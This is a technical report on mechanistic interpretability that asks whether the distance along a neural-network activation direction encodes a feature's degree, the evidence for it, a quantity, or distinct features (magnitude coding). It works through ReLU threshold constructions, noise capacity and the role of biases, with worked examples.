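# Magnitude-dependent meaning along a single activation direction

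## Directions, lengths and features

A neural network turns its input into lists of numbers. Researchers often treat a direction in the space of those lists as one property of the input, such as Arabic text, a curve in an image or positive sentiment, and they usually take distance along the direction as the strength of that property. In magnitude-dependent meaning, this second assumption fails because different distances along one direction stand for different things. This matters for most tools of mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

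An activation vector is the list of numbers that one layer computes for one input. In a language model, each token (a word or a piece of a word) has its own activation vector at every layer. A vector of d numbers is an arrow in a space of d dimensions. A direction is an arrow of length one in that space, used to specify where a vector points regardless of its length. The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The dot product of a vector with a direction is the signed distance the vector extends along that direction. Two vectors are orthogonal if they are at right angles, in which case their dot product is zero.

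Neural networks compute with dot products. A neuron in the next layer multiplies each incoming number by a weight, sums the results, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a nonlinear function. The simplest common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A neuron with a ReLU, weights w and bias b therefore outputs max(0, w·a + b) for an activation vector a.

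The term "feature" is used more loosely. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several objects called features, including single neurons, components of circuits, and directions whose dot product with the activation vector varies with some property. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) distinguishes the vehicle, which is the neuron or direction inside the model, from the content, which is what the vehicle represents, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. This distinction is useful here because a direction whose meaning changes with distance along it would be one vehicle with several contents.

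In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions of a feature. "Any function of the input" is too broad because it includes "cat plus car", which seems like a mixture of two features, cat and car. "Any property that humans understand" is too narrow because a network that predicts protein folding may rely on chemical structure that nobody has named yet. They tentatively settled on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. A simpler working definition is enough for this report: a feature is a property of the input that later computation in the network uses.

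### Three quantities called magnitude

"Magnitude" can mean three different quantities, which can have different values for the same activation vector. The norm is the length of the whole vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and does not depend on a choice of direction. The projection is the vector's dot product with one chosen direction. The coefficient is the weight on one direction when the vector is written as a weighted sum of several directions, so it depends on all the directions in the sum.

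Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, with directions u = (1, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.8). Both directions have length one, and their dot product is 0.6, so they are not orthogonal. If the first feature is present with weight 2 and the second with weight 5, the activation vector is 2u + 5v = (5, 4).

| Activation vector | Norm | Projection on u | Coefficient of u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2u + 5v = (5, 4) | 6.40 | 5 | 2 |
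| 5v = (3, 4) | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 5u + 5v = (8, 4) | 8.94 | 8 | 5 |

In the first row, the projection on u is 5 although the first feature's coefficient is 2, because the second feature adds 5 × 0.6 = 3. In the second row, the first feature is absent but the projection on its direction is still 3, so reading a feature's strength from its projection can be misleading even when the feature is absent.

Reading out with the vector (1, −0.75) instead removes the error. Its dot product is 1 with u and 0 with v, so its dot product with (5, 4) is 5 − 3 = 2, exactly the coefficient of u. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, base their account on this separation between representing a feature and reading it out. Each feature has a representation vector, which the network adds to the activation when the feature is present, and a probe vector, whose dot product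 with the activation recovers the feature's value. In their two-dimensional example, the "cat" and "happy" features have non-orthogonal representation vectors, yet both are recovered perfectly. For exact recovery, a feature's probe vector must be orthogonal to the representation vectors of the other features.

Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same scheme in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*. In their example, later layers must use a readout vector to extract a "yellow" feature from the activation. They add that a perfect linear readout requires the feature's vector to be orthogonal to all the others. The example above shows that this is too strict when there are no more features than dimensions and no feature's direction is a combination of the others. However, the exact readout vector in that example has length 1.25, so it also amplifies any random noise in the activation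 by a quarter.

Garg and colleagues prove that every feature can remain readable even when its representation vector and probe vector are almost orthogonal and all the representation vectors point in nearly the same direction. This construction only works with long vectors. If all the vectors have length one and the permitted error shrinks to zero, the two vectors of each feature must coincide. So it is only safe to speak of "the direction of a feature" under some condition on length.

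Another weakness of the coefficient is that it depends on the chosen decomposition. With a third direction w = (0, 1) in the list, the same activation vector (5, 4) equals both 2u + 5v and 5u + 4w. The coefficient of u is 2 in the first sum and 5 in the second. Both sums use two directions, and the vector alone doesn't determine which sum to choose. Rescaling causes a smaller version of the same problem, since doubling the length of a representation vector halves its coefficient. By contrast, the norm depends only on the activation vector, and the projection on u depends only on that vector and the direction of u.

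### Probes, superposition, autoencoders and steering

A linear probe predicts a property of an input by taking the dot product of the network's activation vector with a set of weights. A researcher fits these weights from outside the network, by collecting activation vectors for inputs whose property is known and finding the weights that best predict it. The researcher can also skip the fitting and project activations onto a direction obtained another way; *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) mentions directions for traits such as evil, sycophancy and hallucination.

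A probe's results depend heavily on how the researcher states the property. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Nanda and colleagues on a small transformer (the architecture behind current language models) trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes classified stones as black or white with only 62–75% accuracy, but classified them as the current player's or the opponent's with 99% accuracy. The higher accuracy shows only that the information is present in a readable form, and testing whether the network uses it requires an intervention.

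The residual stream is the activation vector that researchers most often probe in a transformer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) defines it as the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. Each layer reads from this sum with a linear map and writes back by adding its result. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, and many more neurons communicate through it than it has dimensions.

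This crowding leads to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated it by training small ReLU networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were often present together, the network represented only the two most important, at right angles to each other. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

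The directions in such a pentagon cannot all be orthogonal, so the presence of one feature changes the reading of another, which is called interference. In a regular pentagon of unit arrows, a feature present with weight 1 gives a reading of about 0.31 on each of its two neighbours and about −0.81 on each of the other two. A ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, but the positive ones remain unless a negative bias pushes them below zero too. This interference is tolerable when features are rare, because two of them seldom occur at once.

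Garg and colleagues work out how many dimensions a layer needs to store m features in superposition when at most k are present at a time. If the readout can be any computation, a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k) is enough. If the readout must be a dot product, a number proportional to k² log m is enough, and they prove that this is close to the minimum. In both cases the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, but a linear readout works only when far fewer features are present at once.

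Interference also occurs in a network trained on real text. In the one-layer transformer of *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, the strongest direct connection from the token "IN" makes "utions" more likely as the next token, though "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. Any effect this connection has is harmful, and the most likely explanation for it is that the two tokens have to share a narrow residual stream.

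If features overlap like this, one needs some way to recover the list of directions. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the usual tool: a second network that learns to rewrite activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. In the notation of *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), an encoder maps the activation vector h to non-negative numbers z₁, z₂, …, most of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds the vector as

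ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

where b is a constant vector and the d's are the decoder directions. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and few non-zero entries; the many variants differ mainly in how they enforce the second. Each unit of the dictionary is a latent, with an encoder direction for reading, a decoder direction for writing, and an activation value z. That value is a coefficient in the sense above, so it depends on which other latents the dictionary contains. *SAEScientist-Bench* treats it as the degree to which the input text expresses the feature, which is the standard interpretation and, for the most part, an assumption.

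Steering instead starts with a direction. The experimenter adds a multiple of it to the activation while the model runs, h ← h + αd, and observes how the output changes. The multiplier α is the steering coefficient. The third row of the table above shows the activation from the first row after steering along u with α = 3. The coefficient of u and the projection on u both rise by 3, while the norm rises by about 2.5. The projection on v also rises, by 1.8, although the coefficient of v does not change. The angle between the activation and u falls from 39 to 27 degrees. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, object to the single coefficient because it mixes a change of angle with a change of length.

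### The normalization formulas

Between the residual stream and each layer that reads it, transformers usually insert an operation that rescales the vector. *Layer Normalization* (2016) introduced the older form, LayerNorm. For a vector x with entries x₁ to x_d, mean μ and variance σ² (the average squared distance of the entries from μ), the i-th entry of the result is

LayerNorm(x)ᵢ = gᵢ · (xᵢ − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + bᵢ

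The gains gᵢ and shifts bᵢ are numbers that the network learns, one pair for each entry. The constant ε, around 0.00001, prevents division by zero. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed a simpler version, RMSNorm, without the mean and the shift:

RMSNorm(x)ᵢ = gᵢ · xᵢ / √((x₁² + … + x_d²)/d + ε)

Their own formula has no ε, but *LEMON* (2023) includes it in the formulas for both operations. Without ε, the denominator is the norm of x divided by √d. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Llama, Mistral and Qwen among the language models that use RMSNorm.

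### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that networks store features as directions goes back at least to word embeddings, the vectors that earlier language models assigned to words. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to that for "queen". Elhage, Hume and colleagues turned the idea into a general definition, under which a representation is linear if every feature i has a direction Wᵢ, and features present with values x₁, x₂, … produce the activation vector x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … . The features may be highly nonlinear functions of the input, but the step from features to activation vector must be linear. Anthropic's interpretability team later tightened the definition in *Circuits Updates* (2024). By Lee and colleagues' count, the phrase "linear representation hypothesis"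 had appeared in five papers by the end of 2022 and 612 by December 2025.

Those papers differ in what they assume. In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith (2024), then an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, pointed out that the usual slogan has two readings. The weak reading is that networks represent some or many of the features they use as directions, and the strong reading is that they represent all or the vast majority that way. Smith considered the weak reading well supported and the strong one much more speculative, because successful examples, however many, don't establish what the rest of the network does. To avoid assuming either reading, Smith called the directions "atoms" and kept "feature" for what they represent.

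The evidence since then has gone against the strong form, at least if "all" is taken literally. Lee and colleagues list counterexamples, such as language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak form is less vulnerable, partly because it is so hard to refute. A failure with one feature, layer or model doesn't show that it fails for others, though a success is also little guide to whether it holds elsewhere.

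Both forms concern directions and leave out distance. The definition behind them multiplies each direction by a value xᵢ, which sets the distance along it. Even if each direction is one feature, the definition does not specify how a larger or smaller xᵢ affects the layers that read it.

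## What the strength of an activation can stand for

Researchers have not settled what a larger value along a feature's direction means. *Codebook Features* (2023) proposes replacing continuous activations with discrete codes, partly because a larger value could mean either that the network is more confident a feature is present or that the input contains more of it. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, hold that the meaning depends on the feature. For gradable properties such as weight, loudness or redness, they expect the value to follow the degree of the property. For entities and all-or-nothing properties, they interpret the value as how much evidence the input provides for the entity or property, or how salient it is for predicting the next token.

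They add that the linear view can accommodate other ways of representing features, such as rotation, "as long as intensity scales linearly". This condition is hard to check without a unit of intensity. Doses and counts have units, but nobody has an independent measure of furriness, and evidence that is linear in log-odds is not linear in probability. For most features, an experimenter can only check that stronger activations go with greater intensity.

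*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) uses an SAE to turn texts such as open-ended survey answers into lists of concepts. By default, it records only whether each latent activated on any token, not how strongly, because Carlson considers activation magnitude not well understood, although it does help in generating descriptions of latents. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) makes the same simplification. This discards a lot of variation. In that paper's measurements on the language model Gemma 3 27B, the 95th percentile of active values is nearly six times the 5th.

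### Four meanings

The projection p of an activation vector on some direction may rise with the degree to which the input has one property, such as how angry a message is. In linguistics, degree semantics treats a gradable adjective as a relation between a thing and a degree, so "John is d feet tall" becomes tall(john, d) (*Implementing a Logical Inference System for Japanese Comparatives*, 2025). Under this degree coding, the direction corresponds to "tall" and p to d.

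Alternatively, p may rise with the probability P that a property is present, even if the property is all-or-nothing. For example, a sentence either comes from Shakespeare or doesn't, but its first few words may leave doubt. The natural scale for evidence is the log-odds, log(P/(1 − P)), which is zero when P is one half. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) models an activation vector as approximately a weighted sum of the log-probabilities of concepts given the input. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) proves, for a simplified model of language, that the difference vectors for a concept are parallel if the predicted log-odds of the concept match the true ones whenever the context leaves the concept open.

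The projection may also give the value of a quantity, such as a count or a date. This differs from degree because a smaller value, such as 1820 rather than 1920, does not mean that the date is more weakly present.

Finally, different bands of p may stand for different properties, which is called magnitude coding. For example, values between 1 and 2 could stand for Arabic text and values between 2 and 3 for chess notation. The order of the bands is arbitrary, and there is no intermediate case between Arabic and chess.

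### Four tests

The scaling test checks whether an activation keeps its meaning when the experimenter multiplies the projection p by a constant greater than one and keeps the rest of the vector fixed. If p stands for intensity, an angry message should become angrier. If p stands for log-odds, doubling it from 1 to 2 raises the probability from 73% to 88%, so the property stays the same and the certainty grows. But if p stands for a count, doubling it changes 3 to 6, and if different magnitudes stand for unrelated features, scaling may change the meaning from Arabic to chess. The test needs a meaningful zero, so the experimenter should first correct for interference by subtracting the average projection of inputs without the feature.

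*Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026) reports Cliff's 1959 finding that adverbs such as "slightly" and "extremely" can multiply the intensity people perceive in an adjective by a stable factor. But in the experiments of *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (2026), where models were told to think about a concept during a sentence, adding an intensifier to the instruction changed the concept's activation inconsistently. In some models the effect was reversed. This may only mean that models have poor control over their activations.

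In the monotonicity test, the experimenter varies p and records a later effect, such as the probability of an angry reply. If p carries degree or evidence, the effect should never reverse as p grows. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering three small language models along emotion axes shifted their generated text monotonically. Under magnitude coding, the effect of a middle band must instead rise and then fall. But too much steering can also make an effect fall. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026), outcomes go from too weak to successful to too strong as the steering coefficient grows. The test is therefore informative only within the range of p that ordinary inputs produce.

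The description test uses only the inputs. A person or a language model describes the inputs from one band of p without seeing the others, and the experimenter checks whether the description also fits the other bands. For an anger direction, "angry messages" should fit every band above zero. Evidence coding can fail this test, because a band that corresponds to a 20% probability consists mostly of inputs without the property. Magnitude coding can pass it if the description is vague enough, such as "text", which covers both Arabic and chess notation.

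In the probe test, the experimenter predicts one label from p, first with a single threshold and then with an interval or a p² term, and compares the accuracy on new inputs. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves when ReLU latents can isolate a label. On a single axis, one threshold is enough only if all the label's values lie to one side of all other values. Several thresholds together are enough only if no other value lies between the label's own. The paper also reports results for SAEs trained on clusters of points in a plane. For a cluster surrounded by others, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, rose from 0.405 with one latent to 0.887 with seven.

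The probe test must treat one label at a time, because a standard linear probe with one score per label can distinguish several bands along one direction. *Codebook Features* gives the example softmax(x, 2x − 1, 5x − 7), where softmax turns scores into probabilities. Each score is a linear function of x, but the second is the largest only when x is between 1 and 2, so the probe separates three bands. Its success therefore isn't evidence against magnitude coding.

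| What p carries | Multiplying p by a constant | Later effect as p grows | One description fits all bands | Interval beats single threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | Same property, more of it | Monotone | Yes | No |
| Evidence | Same property, more certain | Monotone | Often not at low p | No |
| Quantity | Different value | Depends on the effect | Yes | For exact values |
| Identity | Possibly another property | Rises and falls for middle bands | No | For middle bands |

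These tests barely distinguish the degree of an emotion from the evidence for it. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for emotions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one experiment, a user reports taking Tylenol, and the prompts differ only in the dose. As the dose becomes life-threatening, activation along "afraid" rises and activation along "calm" falls. Only a number changes, so emotional vocabulary cannot explain the result. This control matters because *World Properties without World Models* (2026), using only averages of context-free word vectors, reproduced much of the other evidence that emotion concepts are decodable. But a larger dose is both more frightening and more certainly dangerous, so the result fits either meaning. One could separate them by comparing a clear case of mild fear with an ambiguous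 case of terror. The clear case should have the higher projection if strength represents evidence, and the ambiguous case should if it represents degree.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) describes an experiment that inserted tokens typical of reasoning into ordinary text. In Gemma 3 12B, this raised the mean activation of supposed reasoning latents from 416.5 to 549.8, close to the 558.3 on genuine reasoning. Because the insertions added signs of reasoning without adding any reasoning, the result suggests that activation strength stands for the strength of the evidence for reasoning rather than the degree of reasoning. However, these figures use the most effective insertion for each latent, and the median activation remained less than half of that on genuine reasoning.

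### Borderline cases

"Warm" and "hot" name regions of one temperature scale, but the boundaries depend on how people use the words. *Scalar Adjective Identification and Multilingual Ranking* (2021) notes that "wonderful" entails "good" but not the reverse. If "hot" likewise entails "warm", each word needs only a lower threshold, and hot things pass both. A listener who takes "warm" to mean "warm but not hot" gives it an upper limit as well. *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* (Cho, 2026) cites findings that people readily infer "not all" from "some" but rarely infer "not hot" from "warm". So "warm" usually needs only a lower threshold, while "some" often needs an upper limit too.

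Some evidence suggests that language models order such words. *BERT Knows Punta Cana is not just beautiful, it's gorgeous* (Garí Soler and Apidianaki, 2020) ranked adjectives with intensity vectors from the language model BERT. *Probing Large Language Models for Scalar Adjective Lexical Semantics* (Lin, Altshuler and Pierrehumbert, 2024) refined the method. It subtracted the vector of the mildest adjective on each scale from that of the strongest, averaged the differences over many scales, and ranked adjectives by the cosine of their angle with the result. This ordered 64–97% of pairs correctly, depending on the model and the word list. A cosine ignores length, so stronger words point more towards the intensity vector but need not lie further along it. Cho varied distance and found that steering every word pair by the same amount erased the differences between pairs, while steering them by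 different amounts preserved some. But Cho chose the amounts, so this does not show that the models store the differences as distances.

Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, tested 22 language models on medical claims with high, moderate, low or very low support. Support is a property of the claim, so an activation whose strength tracks it would be an example of degree coding. The projection on a learned direction rose with the grade in every model, though loosely, with a median rank correlation of 0.37. When Tayebi Arasteh asked the models for the grade, their answers were no better than chance. The signal came largely from the wording and did not transfer between grading systems. A probe can thus find an ordered scale even when no known computation in the model uses its steps. In that case, it is premature to ask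 whether the steps are intensities or identities for the model.

Zhang and colleagues used sentences from reviews rated one to five stars. A linear boundary separated 1-star sentences from the rest most easily and 4-star sentences least easily. This fits the rule that separating the end of a scale from the rest takes one threshold and separating a middle step takes two. The rule does not explain why 4-star sentences were harder to separate than 3-star sentences.

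What a count means depends even more on its use. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) compares "some", "between 3 and 5" and "an even number of", which are progressively less monotone. A readout for "some" needs one threshold on the count, and a readout for "between 3 and 5" needs two. No single interval works for "an even number of", because odd numbers lie between the even ones. If one stroke of a village bell calls the doctor, two the fire brigade and three the priest, the number of strokes is a quantity that also identifies who is called.

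A network does not necessarily keep such values on one axis. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) points out that a linear probe may separate the values of a concept even if no consistent direction leads from one value to another. Vector length can also be misleading. In the model of speech sounds in *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (2026), vectors get shorter at later positions in a word, as they would if length encoded position. But the direction of the vector for a given sound also changes with position, and a method that includes this rotation recovers more information, especially from the fourth position onwards.

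When two unrelated labels share an axis, the position of "neither" determines whether this is magnitude coding. If Arabic is at −1, neither at 0 and chess at +1, one threshold per label is enough, and each half of the axis behaves like an ordinary feature. *Codebook Features* describes this arrangement, with outgoing weights of 1 and −1 followed by a ReLU. If neither is at 0, Arabic at 1 and chess at 2, detecting Arabic requires an interval, and Arabic shows every sign of magnitude coding in the table. The labels must also share a direction exactly, or nearly enough that later layers cannot use the difference. The almost parallel but readable vectors of Garg and colleagues would therefore not qualify as magnitude coding.

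### Where intensity coding ends

Intensity coding is compatible with a decision threshold. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) finds that internal confidence signals in Gemma 3 27B drive the decision whether to answer a question. Suppose the model declines whenever its confidence is below some level. The decision is all-or-nothing, but p still represents only confidence, and raising p never turns an answer back into a refusal. The same is true of several thresholds if their effects accumulate, as when a machine sounds a warning at 80 degrees and also shuts down at 100.

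When raising p removes an effect that a lower value had, the bands may still belong to one scale. A thermostat that heats below 18 degrees and cools above 24 does nothing in between, and someone who knew only the outer bands could guess the middle one. With the village bell, knowing who comes for one stroke and for three doesn't help you guess who comes for two. Interpolation is therefore a workable criterion. If the effects of neighbouring bands predict the effect of the band between them, p is still an intensity for that readout; otherwise it is an identity. The boundary is gradual because some effects are only partly predictable.

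The strength of the same activation can stand for an intensity in one readout and an identity in another. More strokes of the bell make a villager more likely to wake up, so for that effect the number of strokes is an intensity. Villagers also use the number to work out who will come, and for that readout it is an identity. The result of the probe test also depends on the data. If the bell only ever rings once, a single threshold separates the doctor's call from silence, so the test finds no interval, even if the villagers would still understand two strokes.

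The length of an activation vector cannot affect which class a linear classifier without biases picks, because lengthening the vector multiplies every class's score by the same factor. *The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations* (2026) suggests this as a reason why image classifiers encode an object's identity in angles rather than lengths. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports a related result for four language models. They kept 56–94% of their top-five accuracy in predicting the next token when every entry of the final activation vector was reduced to its sign, so much of the content used at the output can be read without magnitudes. Inside a network, however, neurons usually add a bias before the nonlinearity, so distance along a direction can change which of them are active.

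## How thresholds split one direction into several meanings

Let a be the projection of an activation vector on one direction. A ReLU neuron with a bias of −1 computes relu(a − 1), so its output is zero up to the threshold a = 1 and rises with a above it. One such neuron can therefore separate large values of a from small ones, but it cannot pick out a middle band.

### Interval readouts

Three neurons together can pick out a middle band. Consider the sum

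r(a) = relu(a − 1) − 2 relu(a − 2) + relu(a − 3)

The three neurons receive the same projection a, with biases of −1, −2 and −3, and the next layer adds their outputs with weights 1, −2 and 1 to give r. All three are inactive up to a = 1. Between 1 and 2 only the first is active, and r rises to 1. At a = 2 the second switches on and changes the slope from 1 to −1, so r falls back to zero at a = 3. The third then switches on and brings the slope to 1 − 2 + 1 = 0, so r stays at zero. The result is an interval readout, which is nonzero only between 1 and 3. If another ReLU follows, the first two neurons are enough, because it replaces the negative values of relu(a − 1) − 2 relu(a − 2) above a = 3 with zero.

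The negative weight is essential. ReLUs that all rise with a, added with positive weights, can only give a sum that rises too.

The JumpReLU, another activation function with a threshold, returns a unchanged if a exceeds the threshold and zero otherwise. With a threshold of 1 and a = 3, the JumpReLU returns 3, while relu(a − 1) returns 2. Subtracting a JumpReLU with threshold 3 from one with threshold 1 gives an interval readout that equals a between 1 and 3 and zero elsewhere. This readout preserves the position within the band, whereas r returns 0.5 for both a = 1.5 and a = 2.5. The disadvantage is that plain gradient descent cannot adjust the threshold, because the output's derivative with respect to the threshold is zero everywhere except at the jump. Some sparse autoencoders use a workaround to learn it.

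A two-sided threshold zeroes out values between, for example, −1 and 1 and keeps those outside that range. The neurons relu(a − 1) and relu(−a − 1) then each respond to one feature. As in the example with Arabic at −1 and chess at +1, this isn't magnitude coding, because the two features differ in sign.

### Two features on one direction

Suppose that feature A adds 1 to the projection when it is present, and feature B adds 2. The projection is then 0, 1, 2 or 3, and two ReLUs recover B:

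B = relu(a − 1) − relu(a − 2)

Subtracting B's contribution from the projection leaves A:

A = a − 2B

| Features present | a | relu(a − 1) | relu(a − 2) | B | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The projection a works like a two-digit binary number with B as the leading digit. B is present exactly when a is at least 2, so one threshold can detect it. A is present when a is 1 or 3 and absent when a is 0 or 2, so no single threshold or interval can detect it. The network therefore has to detect B first. Subtracting 2B from a leaves either 0 or 1, and one threshold can then detect A.

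"First" refers to logical order and need not mean an earlier layer. Substituting one formula into the other gives A = a − 2 relu(a − 1) + 2 relu(a − 2), which needs only one layer of neurons if a is also passed on. But the formula still contains both of B's neurons, because any readout of A has to rise, fall and rise again as a increases.

This code would confuse an experimenter who steers along the direction. If an input has neither feature, adding 1 to its projection produces A, as expected, but adding 1 again removes A and produces B.

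When features can occur together, the step sizes must give every combination its own sum. If A and B both add 1, a projection of 1 could mean either of them. If three features add 1, 2 and 3, a projection of 3 could mean the third feature alone or the other two together. Steps of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on avoid this ambiguity without leaving any levels unused. If the features never occur together, steps of 1, 2, 3 and so on are enough. Ten features of which at most two occur at once have 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 possible combinations, so they need at least 56 levels, compared with 11 if they never occur together and 1,024 if any combination can occur.

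These examples assume that each feature is either present or absent. In an appendix to their work on superposition, Elhage and colleagues give a scheme for packing two continuous values x and y, both between 0 and 1, into one number:

t = (⌊Zx⌋ + y) / Z

Here Z is a whole number and ⌊Zx⌋ is Zx rounded down. With Z = 10, x = 0.73 and y = 0.4, t is 0.74. The first decimal of t gives x rounded down to 0.7, and the remaining digits give y exactly, so only x loses precision. Rounding is discontinuous, so a ReLU network can only approximate it with steep line segments. Even with segments as wide as 0.1 and Z as small as 3, this code had a lower mean squared error than linear alternatives such as storing only one value or the average of both.

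### Noise and capacity

Levels along a direction are useful only if noise does not blur them together. In a network with superposition, much of the noise is interference from other features. Suppose neighbouring levels are a distance s apart, the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the readout picks the nearest level. A level with neighbours on both sides is misread with probability 2Q(s/(2σ)), where Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. This probability is 32% if the spacing is 2σ, 4.6% if it is 4σ and 0.27% if it is 6σ. The lowest and highest levels are misread half as often.

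In the example with A and B, if σ is 0.25 and all four combinations are equally common, the readout gets B wrong 1.1% of the time and A 3.4% of the time. A is misread more often because it depends on all three boundaries, while B depends only on the one between levels 1 and 2. An error at the middle boundary is also worse than a loss of accuracy, because it replaces A with B.

*High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) makes the same contrast more generally. A small error in a linear code changes the recovered values by a proportionally small amount. Discontinuous codes can be more compact. For example, a code can store only the largest values and their positions in a list, but one corrupted position then makes the result unrecognizable.

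The formula for B also switches less sharply than this calculation assumes. At a = 1.2, where the nearest level is 1, it returns 0.2 instead of zero. The steeper readout 2 relu(a − 1.25) − 2 relu(a − 1.75) returns exactly zero up to 1.25 and exactly one from 1.75, so errors of up to 0.25 in a don't change its output. This doubles the weights, and tolerating larger errors requires even larger weights.

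The range needed grows quickly with the number of features. The table compares the greatest length the activation vector needs when all the features share one direction and when each has its own orthogonal direction. Lengths are in multiples of s, the amount a feature adds along its own direction when present.

| Number of features | One direction, any combination | One direction, never together | Orthogonal directions, any combination |
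|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 15 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10 | 3.2 |

If features can occur in any combination, each additional feature roughly doubles the range of magnitudes needed. The number of features that fit along one direction therefore grows only logarithmically with the available length. When each feature has its own direction, the bounds of Garg and colleagues allow the number of features to grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

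Features stored along separate directions also interfere with each other. Two random directions in d dimensions have a dot product of typical size 1/√d, so k other active features, each of strength s, produce interference with a standard deviation of about s√(k/d). With 1,000 dimensions and ten other active features, this is 0.1s, so a threshold at s/2 is five standard deviations away and errors occur about three times in ten million. With 50, the error rate is about 1.3%. A magnitude code in the same layer would be subject to this interference and also add to it, since a projection of 3 disturbs neighbouring directions three times as much as a projection of 1.

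Elhage and colleagues doubt that networks use such codes widely. Most of a network's computation is linear, so the network would have to unpack the values before using them. Gradient descent may also struggle to learn packing and unpacking functions whose steep segments match. They estimate that their scheme needs 36 neurons before it beats linear compression. They expect superposition to scale better, but call this an intuition. Their argument against these codes is weakest where dimensions are scarce and features rarely or never occur together.

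Some evidence suggests that language models filter out small disturbances. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated residual-stream activations in six models towards chosen directions and measured the change near the output. Small rotations had little effect, which they call an activation plateau. Rotation towards a single concept, such as wealth or gender, ended the plateau sooner than rotation towards a mixture of two concepts. This would be expected if the models suppress interference but let features through. A magnitude code would need a separate plateau at each level. The experiment can't show whether such plateaus exist, because it kept the length of the activation vector fixed.

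### Why biases matter

Without biases, a ReLU network cannot distinguish magnitudes along a ray from the origin. Such a network alternates between matrix multiplications and ReLUs:

f(x) = W_L relu(W_{L−1} … relu(W₁x) …)

For any positive number c, matrix multiplication satisfies W(cx) = cWx, and the ReLU satisfies relu(cz) = c relu(z) because multiplying by a positive number does not change a sign. Multiplying the input by c therefore multiplies the output of every layer by c, so f(cx) = c f(x). When the outputs are class scores, the winning class stays the same, as it does for a linear classifier without biases. If the network ends in a softmax, the scaling makes the probabilities more or less extreme but does not change their order.

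Geng, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar Invariant Networks with Zero Bias*, extend this proof to convolutions, pooling and skip connections. They also trained image classifiers with and without biases and tested them on dimmed images. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the accuracy of the network with biases fell from 75.4% on normal images to 47.3% when every pixel value was multiplied by 0.1, and to 0.1% when the factor was 0.001. The network without biases stayed at 73.8% throughout. Accuracy fell to 0.1% because the biases alone determine the output as the image approaches zero, so the network with biases gives every image the same label.

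The equation also prevents an output from responding only within an interval of magnitudes along a direction u. For positive a, f(au) = a f(u), so each output is proportional to a. The equation imposes few other limits. *Approximating Positive Homogeneous Functions with Scale Invariant Neural Networks* (2023) proves that ReLU networks with two hidden layers and no biases can approximate any continuous function with this scaling property.

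However, the proof applies only when the whole input is rescaled. If the activation vector is (a, 1), a neuron with weights (1, −1) and no bias computes relu(a − 1). The constant second entry acts as the bias, so the value of a can still determine which meaning applies. Smooth activation functions are also an exception, because their output doesn't scale in proportion to their input. The GELU, which is common in language models, maps 1 to 0.84 and 2 to 1.95, more than twice as much. Batch normalization can also introduce a bias, even where the preceding layer has none, because after training it multiplies each neuron's input by one constant and adds another, using averages collected during training.

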